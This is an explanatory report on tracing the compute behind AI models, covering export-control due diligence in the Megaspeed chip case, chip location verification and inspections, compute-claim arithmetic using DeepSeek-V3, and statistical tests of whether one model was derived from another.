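| Cloud provider cannot confirm that none of its users has a Chinese headquarters | Yes; Alibaba was a customer | Yes, and lawful at the time |

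Only two signs clearly apply to Megaspeed, and many honest companies would show both, so counting signs would not have distinguished it from an ordinary new cloud company in South-East Asia. The doubts about its headquarters and data centres are more informative because an honest company can usually resolve such doubts by producing documents and allowing site visits.

The guidance also recommends seven checks. The first is the customer's date of incorporation, because a company formed after October 2022 may exist to get around the controls. Megaspeed passes this check because its legal entity dates from 2015, but its chip business dates from 2023. A company keeps its incorporation date when it is sold, so an investigator should also ask when the current business began and when the current owners took over.

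The second check is of the ownership structure, to see whether the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. According to Nvidia, Megaspeed passed on share ownership, but share ownership doesn't establish where a company is headquartered. The third check is whether the order fits the customer's business. Megaspeed, a former games subsidiary with $5.7 million, should have had to explain its orders, and the explanation might have revealed Alibaba's part in the financing.

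BIS also tells suppliers to warn customers that American export rules apply and to obtain a signed certificate naming the end user and the intended use. It is not publicly known whether Megaspeed signed one. If it did, a prosecutor could compare each statement in it with what happened.

The last two checks are on the data centre. It should confirm in writing that the end user may operate there and that it has the infrastructure, and BIS recommends that suppliers visit or send an independent auditor. Sites able to run more than 10 megawatts of such servers deserve extra scrutiny. Each chip needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the rest of the server, so 136,000 chips would need about 200 megawatts before cooling. An investigator can compare that figure with the data centres' electricity contracts, which are harder to fake than an office.

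Nvidia says it made such visits, but a visit can confirm only what was there that day. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, set up "ghost" data centres in South-East Asia to pass audits and then shipped the chips onward. The accusation is unproven, but this method would fool an auditor who visited only once and announced the date in advance.

### What a supplier could have seen at the time

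In November 2023 Nvidia could have learned from company records that its new partner had changed hands days earlier and had recently belonged to a Chinese group. The partner's low cash balance would have appeared in that year's accounts, filed some months later. The mismatch between imports and data centre space could emerge only as the chips arrived. Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells most of its data centre chips through distributors, server makers and other partners, so its own sales records may not have shown how many chips one end customer was accumulating.

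Reporters found other signs after Nvidia had stopped selling. The *Straits Times* found no activity at Megaspeed's Singapore office in October 2025. *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm* (Liang, 2026) reports that Swiftdata moved its registered address to the design firm's premises in April 2026. These findings are little evidence of what a careful supplier should have noticed in 2023. A quiet office is also normal for a company whose work happens in data centres elsewhere, and many small companies register at an address where they do no business.

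An honest founder might have shown nearly all the early signs, including a new business, little cash, Chinese customers and a recent change of owner. But Nvidia was about to sell Megaspeed billions of dollars' worth of chips, so it was reasonable to demand proof. An honest company would have needed only a few days to provide its financing agreements, its executives' usual place of work and the power capacity of each site.

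### Listed companies and their replacements

Advanced Engineering Research Organization, a Pakistani firm, has been on the Entity List since 2014. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that in October 2024 BIS added other parties to the list, saying they had worked for the firm as front companies or procurement agents. BIS said the firm had used other companies to hide the end users from American exporters, and had bought controlled goods for a government agency that oversees cruise missile and drone programmes. Ten years after its own listing, the firm was evidently still able to find others to buy for it.

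*Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026), by the American think tank CSIS, argues that the list loses value when it stops growing because procurement networks keep moving to new intermediaries. When CSIS wrote, BIS had made no additions since October 2025. Megaspeed's listing in November 2026 may have come late partly because additions had stopped.

BIS's new list also omits at least three of Megaspeed's subsidiaries, unless the company has closed or sold them since its 2024 accounts. Those accounts show seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets, according to Cheong and Liang. The list names seven companies, but at most four can be subsidiaries, because the other three are Megaspeed itself, its parent and Apex. While the Affiliates Rule remains suspended, the listing does not automatically cover a separately registered subsidiary. An exporter who receives an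 order from an unlisted subsidiary should still treat it as a serious warning, and other licence requirements may apply.

### Ship numbers and chip numbers

Like some owners of listed companies, many owners of sanctioned oil tankers re-register to evade restrictions. An owner can change a ship's name and its flag, the country where it is registered, within days. But every large merchant ship also has a seven-digit number under a scheme of the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency. The number stays with the hull from construction to scrapping, even if the ship's name, flag or owner changes, and it must be permanently marked on the ship.

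In July 2019 Gibraltar detained a tanker called Grace 1 on suspicion of taking Iranian oil to Syria. Panama had recently struck the ship off its register. When it left in August, it was called Adrian Darya 1 and flew Iran's flag. The US Treasury blocked the ship at the end of that month and listed it under the number 9116412, which it had also carried as Grace 1. A port or insurer would have missed the connection if it searched for the old name instead of the number.

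The last digit of a ship's seven-digit identification number guards against copying errors. It should match the final digit of the sum of the first six digits multiplied by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2 respectively. For 9116412, the sum is 63 + 6 + 5 + 24 + 12 + 2 = 112, which ends in 2. The check does not stop fraud, since some tankers broadcast the number of a scrapped ship. Inspectors expose them by comparing the broadcast with the hull or with photographs of the original ship.

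A Singapore company's registration number, like a Legal Entity Identifier, stays the same when the company changes its name, so a search by number would have connected Megaspeed to 7Road International, a name that BIS also lists as an alias. The number doesn't help if the owners form a new company, which costs a few hundred dollars. Replacing a tanker costs millions, so its owner has good reason to keep the old hull, and with it the old identification number.

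An AI company's chips are like a ship's hull in that they can still be identified after the company re-registers. Smugglers can peel off Nvidia's labels, but software can still read the serial number stored in the hardware. If Megaspeed's census records serial numbers and investigators can compare them with Nvidia's sales records, they could establish which of the 136,000 chips are missing. The census would be more convincing if someone other than the law firm Megaspeed hired could repeat it. Even a complete count would not show who had been using the chips over the internet.

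## Tracing the computing power behind a model

Developers often sum up a training run in a sentence such as "we trained it on 500 H100s in Malaysia". An investigator can check the number and type of chips, where they were, how long the run lasted and who used them, but each requires different evidence. That evidence depends largely on whether the developer owned or rented the chips.

### Owned and rented chips

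If Tern owned its chips, it would have invoices, delivery records and electricity bills, and an investigator could compare the chips' serial numbers with the supplier's. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe how an auditor might pick a random sample of chips and follow each one through the purchase order, the export filing, the carrier's tracking data and the warehouse receipt. They rate this method's effectiveness as low because sellers can forge documents and resale chains run through many small firms in several countries. The method works best for catching American companies that sell directly to a prohibited customer.

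Tern rents its chips, so the operator of the Malaysian data centre has most of the evidence. It knows who signed the contract, who paid, how many chips Tern reserved and for how many hours, and probably the network addresses from which Tern's staff logged in. It usually doesn't know what the chips computed. Tern Pte in Singapore signed the contract, but the engineers who designed and supervised the run were in Hangzhou. "Trained in Malaysia" would accurately describe where the machines were, but would be of little use to a regulator.

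### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until November 2026, American export rules put few limits on renting computing power. BIS advised in January 2009, and again in 2014, that the rules did not cover computing power supplied over a grid or cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The provider kept the machine and its software and sent the customer the results.

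The rule that took effect on 19 November keeps part of that position. The licence requirement applies to the chips, not the rental contract. A supplier needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies that meet the headquarters test for China, Macau or another embargoed country. TPP, or total processing performance, is the measure of chip power used in US export rules. Morrison Foerster explains that the requirement also applies when an operator starts using its existing chips in this way, even if it took no part in the original export.

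A chip's TPP is roughly the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. A data centre therefore crosses the threshold of 12 million TPP with its 758th H100. That is about 95 standard servers with eight chips each, which draw a little over one megawatt before cooling. The newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them cross the threshold.

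The threshold applies to one data centre or to several "linked" ones, meaning sites that operate as a unified whole by sharing resources and workloads. Splitting a training run between two halls of 400 H100s each wouldn't keep a customer below the threshold, because chips working on one run must constantly exchange results, so the halls would have to be linked. A customer with unrelated jobs in separate data centres might stay below the threshold at each of them.

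It is less clear whether the threshold applies to each Chinese customer at a shared site or to all of them combined. Morrison Foerster describes compute provided to "companies", while Wiley describes compute provided to "an entity". If the total counts, four customers with 200 H100s each would cross the threshold together. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the compute that serves these customers, which would be wise under either reading.

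Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) gives the deadline as 17 February 2027. BIS will accept comments on the rule until 19 January, so it may still change the threshold or the definition of linked sites. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's statements about the legal status of earlier rentals contestable. An investigator examining a 2025 training run should start from BIS's position at the time, but a company that relied on that position may find BIS less accommodating now.

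The separate licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia and four other countries exempts American groups but otherwise applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Tern's Malaysian provider must therefore apply for its next shipment even if it has no Chinese customers. The application must name an end user and a quantity, which creates a record that did not exist when the provider bought its older chips.

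The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also removes a control on the weights of certain advanced models whose developers kept them private. Copying such weights from Malaysia to Hangzhou will not require a licence under that control, although other export rules may still apply. A model with 671 billion weights, stored at one byte each, takes about an hour and a half to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. An investigator may have to look for evidence of the transfer in the data centre's network logs, if the operator has kept them.

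### What cloud providers know about their customers

The new rule works only if data centres know who their customers are. According to a report in The Information that Faisal summarises, Nvidia now requires neoclouds, companies that buy its chips and rent them out, to give it lists of their customers and each customer's needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia has not published these requirements.

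A compute provider collects registration documents, looks for links to restricted companies and asks what the customer will use the compute for. Companies call these checks "know your customer", a term borrowed from banking. Avellar and Grunewald judge the checks moderately effective before a sale, but note that the checks do not monitor what happens afterwards. They rate comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business as less effective. That comparison would not flag an AI start-up secretly working for somebody else.

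Suppose a Hangzhou company forms four companies in Singapore, each with a local director, and each rents 700 H100s from the same cloud provider through its own account. Every account is below the threshold, but together they use about 44 million TPP. The provider might notice that one bank account pays all four bills. If the four companies are training one model together, the provider would also see heavy traffic between their machines, which unrelated customers would have no reason to generate. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors look for such patterns by checking how much capacity each cloud provider has assigned to each customer. The method requires access to the provider's records, and nobody yet uses it for export controls.

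Checks also take up honest customers' time. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, Martin (2026) interviewed Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia. Rudometkin supported safeguards against bad actors but said customers who had already passed screening now faced an entirely new layer of compliance.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

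A chip can help prove where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long this takes. No signal travels faster than light, so the distance to the chip can't be more than the speed of light times half the round-trip time.

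Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 2.5 × 300 = 750 km away, because the signal has to travel both ways. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so the chip isn't there. A reply from Shenzhen would take at least 17 milliseconds, and about 26 through optical fibre, where light travels at roughly two thirds of its full speed. A 13-millisecond reply would also rule out mainland China and the island of Hainan, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore.

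A slow reply proves much less. Congested networks and indirect cable routes add delay, and an operator can add more on purpose, so a 20-millisecond reply could come from Shenzhen or from a badly connected building next door to the landmark. The test can therefore show that a chip is outside China, but not that it is inside. Landmarks need to be close to where honest operators keep their chips, so that replies arrive quickly enough to show this. Hanoi is less than 200 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would need a reply within about a millisecond to rule out every site in China.

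Combining several landmarks narrows the area, because the chip has to be within range of all of them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on chips at known locations. With 167 landmarks, the method placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site and located a B200 to within 44 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the best achievable accuracy is about 20 miles, or 32 km. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not one data centre in Johor from its neighbour, and not always one in Johor from one across the strait in Singapore.

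An operator might hide that a chip is in Shenzhen by having a small computer in Singapore answer questions for it. If only the chip holds the key needed to answer, the computer must forward each question to Shenzhen, and the added delay reveals the relay. But an operator who can extract the key and copy it to Singapore avoids this delay. As a defence, *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* ties each reply to a map of tiny delays inside the chip. The map differs from chip to chip, and a stand-in did not reproduce it.

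*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that signal delay is harder to spoof than satellite positioning reported by the chip's owner or location guesses based on internet addresses. A 2024 report by Brass and Aarne for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that setting up and running several dozen landmarks for this method would cost less than $1 million over several years, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026).

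But a chip in a crate or a warehouse can't respond, and an operator can switch a chip off, so a missing response could mean smuggling, a repair or a power cut. The method also doesn't help much with rented compute. The chips that Tern uses are in Malaysia, where their owner says they are, and would pass every location check.

### Nvidia's tool and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its free monitoring software. The software lets customers prove the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data centre chips, fewer than the 136,000 that Megaspeed alone reportedly imported. Nvidia also promised to keep visiting customers' sites.

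The announcement gave no start date and did not explain what would happen to an operator that refused. Voltgrid News reports that the tool's signed reports work only on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The H100s and H200s that American prosecutors say smugglers relabelled belong to an older generation. A buyer planning to divert chips would have no reason to keep the software running after delivery, so the requirement is useful mainly if Nvidia follows up on chips that stop reporting.

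Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to attach the act to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. The act was not yet law in early December. Another part of the package would address Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad.

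As drafted, the Chip Security Act would accept inspections, companies' own attestations or signal-delay checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Attestations are much weaker evidence because a smuggler could sign a false one, so the Act's effectiveness would depend heavily on which option the Commerce Department chose.

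The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors it, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, though never in writing, that tracking was feasible. The practical evidence suggests that it is. Reuters reported in 2025, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips. CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants the bill passed, says prototypes already work on the H100. However, Google's chips are in its own data centres, where it has no reason to falsify their location. Nobody has yet tested such a system on thousands of owners who want to hide where their chips are.

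### Registries, inspections and usage records

A chip registry would list every advanced chip by serial number, with its owner and location, and record each sale. An investigator who read a serial number off a server could then look up who was supposed to have the chip. No government runs a complete registry of this kind for AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS has the quantities and end users named in licence applications and export filings, but these records cover past shipments and do not show what a site contains today. BIS requires current inventory logs and twice-yearly reports only from certain approved data centres.

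*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal to keep a worldwide registry of chips on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party can secretly rewrite. This would make old entries hard to alter, but an owner could still leave a false entry or sell a chip without recording the sale, so someone would still have to inspect the chips.

Inspectors don't need to check every chip. If 1 percent of an operator's chips are missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 5 percent chance (0.99^300) of including none of the missing ones. Checking 300 chips would find at least one missing chip about 19 times out of 20, even in a fleet as large as Megaspeed's. The inspector has to choose the sample from the supplier's sales records, since an operator's own list would leave out the chips it had sold.

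Inspectors also need to check that the chips are real. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment alleging that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro used non-working replicas, complete with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to stand in for servers already sent to China. One of the men allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's law firm during the inspection. Switching on the machines and reading their serial numbers electronically would have exposed the replicas. Another proposal is to order an owner, at short notice, to send back a few chips chosen by serial number. Avellar and Grunewald rate this highly effective, though nobody has tried it for export controls and a cloud company might object to dismantling a working server.

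A chip's location and serial number don't show what it has been used for. Chips already measure their own temperature and power use, and a tamper-resistant log of these readings would show whether a chip had run at full load for three months or sat idle. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips also occasionally record a compact fingerprint of the weights they are working on. An inspector could then check the records from a sample of chips against the developer's account of a training run. The log would have to resist tampering by an owner with physical control of the chips, and developers would want assurance that it did not leak their work. Such cryptographic records matter most in inspections between governments that don't trust each other.

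### How many chips have been diverted

Estimates of AI chip smuggling vary widely because smugglers don't report their shipments. Grunewald and Fist's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) uses public reports to estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) gives a looser figure of tens of thousands a year.

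Sales values offer a rough comparison. Tom's Hardware cited reports that Chinese companies had obtained more than $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in three months. At $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be 20,000 chips in a quarter, or 80,000 a year at the same pace. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed price, because smuggled chips can sell for much more than the official price. Both figures also date from 2025 or earlier, and a single case could change the total. The 136,000 chips at issue in the Megaspeed case are almost as many as the 2024 median for the whole country, though Nvidia says it accounted for all of them.

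Customs statistics might eventually give a better estimate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a method that compares recorded chip trade with the trade expected without evasion, to find countries that import suspiciously many chips. This can identify a country but not a particular company, and a legitimate building boom would look much the same at first.

Two much larger numbers are easily mistaken for estimates of smuggled Nvidia chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee said in November 2026 that Nvidia had sold at least 879,000 chips to companies linked to China's military, as Appel (2026) reports in *Investigations of Nvidia mount amid growing questions of AI chip sales*. The Commerce Department had approved those sales, so they were not diversion. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* mentions an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than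 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. That would be a serious evasion, but it involves factory orders, not resold Nvidia chips.

A Chinese company that trained a model on Nvidia chips did not necessarily break American law. Nvidia sold some slower chips to China legally, and since January 2026 BIS has considered licences case by case for chips below 21,000 TPP, such as the H200. Determining whether the company broke the law requires first knowing when it bought the chips and exactly which ones they were.

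### Checking whether the claimed compute is enough

An outsider without access to the data centre can check whether a developer's account of its training is consistent by comparing the compute available with the compute needed. The compute available is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and their utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed they achieved. Pre-training needs roughly six operations per active weight per token of text, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it.

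DeepSeek disclosed enough in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) for others to trace the computing power behind the model. The company reported pre-training it on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market.

| Quantity | Figure | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Active weights per token | 37 billion | Inspect the published model |
| Training text | 14.8 trillion tokens | Only DeepSeek's word |
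| Operations needed | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million, or 54 days on 2,048 chips | Only DeepSeek's word |
| Top speed of an H800 on 16-bit numbers | 989 trillion operations a second | Nvidia's specifications |
| Operations available at top speed | 9.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million × 3,600 × 989 trillion |
| Implied utilisation | 35 percent | 3.3 ÷ 9.5 |

A utilisation of 35 percent is believable, since chips in large runs spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, which the H800 processes twice as fast, and measured against that speed the utilisation was only about 17 percent. A result of 80 percent would have needed a very good explanation, and one above 100 percent would have meant that the account was false.

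The check cannot show whether DeepSeek used H800s or H100s. The H100 has the same top speed as the H800 and differs mainly in having faster connections between chips, so the arithmetic would give the same result if DeepSeek had used H100s that it was not allowed to buy. The report describes elaborate engineering to cope with slow connections, which would have been less necessary on H100s, but this at most suggests that DeepSeek used H800s. The arithmetic also doesn't show where the chips were. DeepSeek said that its figures left out earlier research and experiments, so they do not measure all the compute that the company had.

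A Chinese company renting 757 H100s, one fewer than the number that triggers the new American licence requirement, would need about 147 days to match DeepSeek's 2.66 million chip-hours. If it were as efficient as DeepSeek, it could train a model of the same size in that time without its data centre needing a licence on this ground. The threshold limits how much compute such a customer can use at once, but not for how long. Training a current leading model this way would still be impractical, because it takes tens of thousands of chips or more.

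Suppose Tern says it trained a model from scratch on 256 rented H100s in 60 days, with the same number of active weights and the same amount of text as DeepSeek's model. That is about 370,000 chip-hours, a seventh of what DeepSeek used. Even running nonstop at their top 8-bit speed, the chips would have performed only 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, about 80 percent of the number needed. Tern may have used more chips than it admits, run them for longer, or trained on less text. It may also have started from weights that another company had already trained, as Harvey did openly when it built Tenet with about 150 chips in two months.

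## Testing whether one model was built from another

One explanation for Tern's missing compute is that its engineers began with another company's weights. A tester can investigate this by comparing Tern's model with the models it might have come from.

Models resemble one another for many reasons, but a suspect model is derived from a source model only if its developer started from the source's weights. Copying a published design or training on the same text doesn't count. Distillation can transfer a skill without the weights, so detecting it takes different evidence.

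Ancestry tests work because developers normally start training from random weights, so two teams that train the same design on the same text still end up with different weights. Further training usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derived model's weights stay close to its parent's, and it repeats many of its parent's answers and mistakes. Testers can compare the weights if they have access to them, and otherwise they can compare the models' answers.

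| What the tester has | What the tester compares | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Both models' weights | The numbers themselves | Many companies offer a model only as an online service |
| The source's weights or training records, but only answers from the suspect | Traces of the source's mistakes or training order in those answers | The source's developer may have to help |
| Only answers from both | How often the two models agree | Unrelated models also agree often |

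### Comparing the weights

A tester who has both sets of weights can compare the matching parts of the two models. The weights in each layer of a language model form several large tables of numbers. The correlation between a table and an exact copy of it is 1, while tables from two independent training runs usually have a correlation near 0. Fine-tuning typically lowers the correlation only a little below 1. A developer can try to hide copying by reordering the rows or rescaling the numbers in ways that leave the model's answers unchanged, so researchers have designed more robust comparisons. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* describes two of them. HuRef uses the directions of weight vectors, which barely change in fine-tuning, and REEF compares the models' internal representations.

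Sionic AI, a South Korean start-up, wrote that document after publicly relying on a poor statistic. The South Korean government is funding a 1.46 trillion won competition to build AI models from scratch. A fine-tuned foreign model doesn't qualify, although building on one is common in South Korea. Moon (2026) reports in *Chinese AI powers half of Korea's new models* that nearly half of the models Korean developers had released that year were built on Chinese technology, mostly Alibaba's.

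On 1 January 2026, Sionic AI's chief executive, Seok-hyun Ko, claimed that Upstage, one of the five competing teams, had broken the rule by deriving its model, Solar Open 100B, from GLM-4.5-Air, made by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Ko's evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity between parts of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which are short lists of numbers that rescale the signals passing between the larger tables.

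Ko had used cosine similarity, which treats each list of numbers as an arrow and measures how nearly two arrows point the same way. It is the sum of the products of matching numbers, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. For the lists (4, 6, 5, 5) and (5, 5, 4, 6), the products add up to 100 and each arrow has a length of √102, so the cosine similarity is 100 ÷ 102, or 0.98. But the correlation, which subtracts each list's average before comparing, is 0, because the two lists differ from their average of 5 in different positions. LayerNorm weights start at 1 and mostly stay positive during training, so almost any two models will have a high cosine similarity on those weights.

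Upstage replied the next day at a livestreamed public session attended by about 70 people from industry and government. According to Digital Today, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, said the LayerNorm weights made up about 0.0004 percent of the model. Kim also compared the models' tokenizer vocabularies, the lists of words and word fragments into which each model splits text. Solar's has 196,000 entries and shares about 80,000, or 41 percent, with the other model's. Kim said tokenizers from the same family generally share more than 70 percent.

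Ko apologised on 3 January, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Sionic AI's re-analysis then added the comparisons missing from the accusation. The table gives Sionic AI's figures for the layer where each pair's cosine similarity was highest.

| Pair | Known relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | In dispute | 0.99 | 0.02 |
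| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | INTELLECT-3 is a fine-tuned GLM | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Microsoft's Phi has as high a cosine similarity to each of the other two models as they have to each other. The correlations, however, distinguish the one real descendant from the rest. Sionic AI still concluded that LayerNorm weights alone are not enough to determine whether one model came from another. This is right, because someone could copy a model and replace only those weights.

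Upstage's training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, were better evidence. A model trained from random numbers produces nonsense at first and improves gradually, while one that began as GLM would write fluently from the start. Upstage supplied this evidence itself, so an examiner would still want assurance, such as signed and dated records, that the files were genuine.

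### Naver's borrowed part

Developers soon compared the weights of a model from another entrant, Naver Cloud. The model used a vision encoder, the component that turns images into signals a language model can process. Lee (2026), in *Naver Admits Use of Chinese AI Technology in Korea's Sovereign AI Model*, reports that the encoder's weights had a cosine similarity of 99.51 percent with those of the encoder in Alibaba's Qwen models, and a correlation of at least 98.98 percent. This time the correlation was high too, which the flaw in Ko's argument could not explain.

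Naver acknowledged using an external encoder, calling this "a high-level engineering decision", and said it had developed the language model itself entirely in-house, according to The Asia Business Daily. On 15 January the science ministry eliminated Naver from the competition. Officials said Naver had stated in its own technical report that it used existing open weights unchanged for both its video and audio encoders. According to the ministry's briefing in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea's Sovereign AI Project* (2026), Naver later argued that the encoder was a small part of the model and that it had its own encoders, but the evaluation had already ended.

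The ministry tested whether each team had started from newly initialised weights and trained them itself. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026) reports that ten outside specialists read the teams' technical reports and training logs. Upstage passed, though some reviewers criticised how it and SK Telecom had credited earlier work. Officials treated this as a question of ethics that did not affect whether the two companies had trained their own models. Naver accepted the decision to cut it and chose not to reapply.

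Upstage's next model, however, does not fit neatly into either category. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that about 2.3 percent of the new model's 250 billion weights, or almost 6 billion, began as weights from Solar Open 1, the portion that survived a change of design. Strictly, Solar Open 2 is a derived model, though its parent belongs to the same company. A tester who compared only the other 97.7 percent would find no sign that it was derived. Upstage still passed the second round, as *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reported in August. The government expects to choose two finalists in February, according to *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (Lee, 2026).

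### The claim about Huawei's Pangu model

On 30 June 2025 Huawei published the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a model with 72 billion weights. Four days later an entity called HonestAGI posted a paper on the code-sharing site GitHub claiming that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) calculates the standard deviation, a measure of how widely numbers are spread, for each of the four tables in each layer that control attention, which determines how much each word influences the others. It then compares how this spread changes from layer to layer in the two models. Zhang (2025), writing for the business site TMTPost, reports a correlation of 0.927 between the two models' patterns.

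A standard deviation reduces millions of numbers to one, so matching profiles are much weaker evidence than matching tables. Developers who use similar designs, starting values and training settings could get similar profiles without sharing any weights. Ruling this out requires measuring many unrelated models. HonestAGI measured 13 models besides Pangu, but nine belong to the Qwen family, and three of the other four are versions of Meta's Llama. With so few independent models, it is hard to tell how unusual 0.927 is.

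HonestAGI also found a copyright notice naming Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's published code. The notice suggests that somebody at Huawei reused Alibaba's code, but a company can run its own weights with borrowed code. Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, said on 5 July that Pangu was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen* (2025). Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* adds that the lab acknowledged using other open-source code.

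The accuser's identity is also unclear. Zhang describes an unnamed author claiming to be a Korean student at the University of Costa Rica, but *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models* (2026) lists six authors for the paper in its references. Somebody later deleted the analysis from GitHub, though The Decoder notes that an archived copy survives. Press accounts of Huawei's statement mention no training logs or checkpoints like those Upstage showed, so neither the claim nor the denial has strong support. Both sets of weights are public, so anyone could repeat the measurement with more unrelated models.

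### Agreement compared with unrelated models

If Tern offers its model only as an online service, a tester can send it questions but can't see its weights. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) presents a test for this situation. The tester draws random short prompts, avoiding openings such as "To be or not to", which nearly every model would continue in the same way. The tester sends the same prompts to the suspect, the suspected parent and a group of control models, which are similar models that are certainly not ancestors of the suspect. For each prompt, the tester records only the first token of each reply.

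The test measures the agreement rate, the fraction of prompts on which two models give the same token. If the suspect agrees with the suspected parent significantly more often than with each control, the tester concludes that the suspect was derived from that parent. The controls matter because a high rate is weak evidence by itself. In the researchers' collection, the two most similar pre-trained models agreed on 64 percent of random prompts.

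In an invented example, the tester uses 3,000 prompts and ten controls. Tern's model agrees with the suspected parent on 62 percent of them, and with the closest control on 48 percent. To see whether luck could explain the gap, the tester divides it by the amount of random variation to expect in such a gap. That amount depends on the number of prompts and on the average of the two rates, which is 55 percent:

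z = (0.62 − 0.48) ÷ √(2 × 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 3,000) = 0.14 ÷ 0.0128 = 10.9

The gap is nearly 11 times the typical random variation. The tester converts the gap into a p-value, the probability of getting a gap at least this large by luck if the suspected parent were really no closer to Tern's model than the control is. Here the p-value is about 6 × 10⁻²⁸, while the usual limit is 0.05, or one chance in twenty. Ten comparisons give more chances for a lucky result, so the tester uses stricter limits for the smaller p-values, beginning with 0.05 ÷ 10 for the smallest. The closest control gives the largest p-value, and even that is far below the strictest limit, so all ten comparisons pass.

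The p-value measures how well chance explains the gap, not the probability that Tern is innocent. The gap could have another cause. For example, Tern's model and the suspected parent may both have been trained on the same large collection of Chinese web text, while all ten controls learned mostly from English. Suppose the tester adds an eleventh control, an unrelated Chinese model that agrees with Tern's on 61 percent of the prompts. The gap shrinks to one point, z falls to 0.8 and the p-value rises to about 0.21, so the tester could no longer conclude that Tern's model is derived. An accusation against Tern could therefore depend on whether the tester had thought to include that control.

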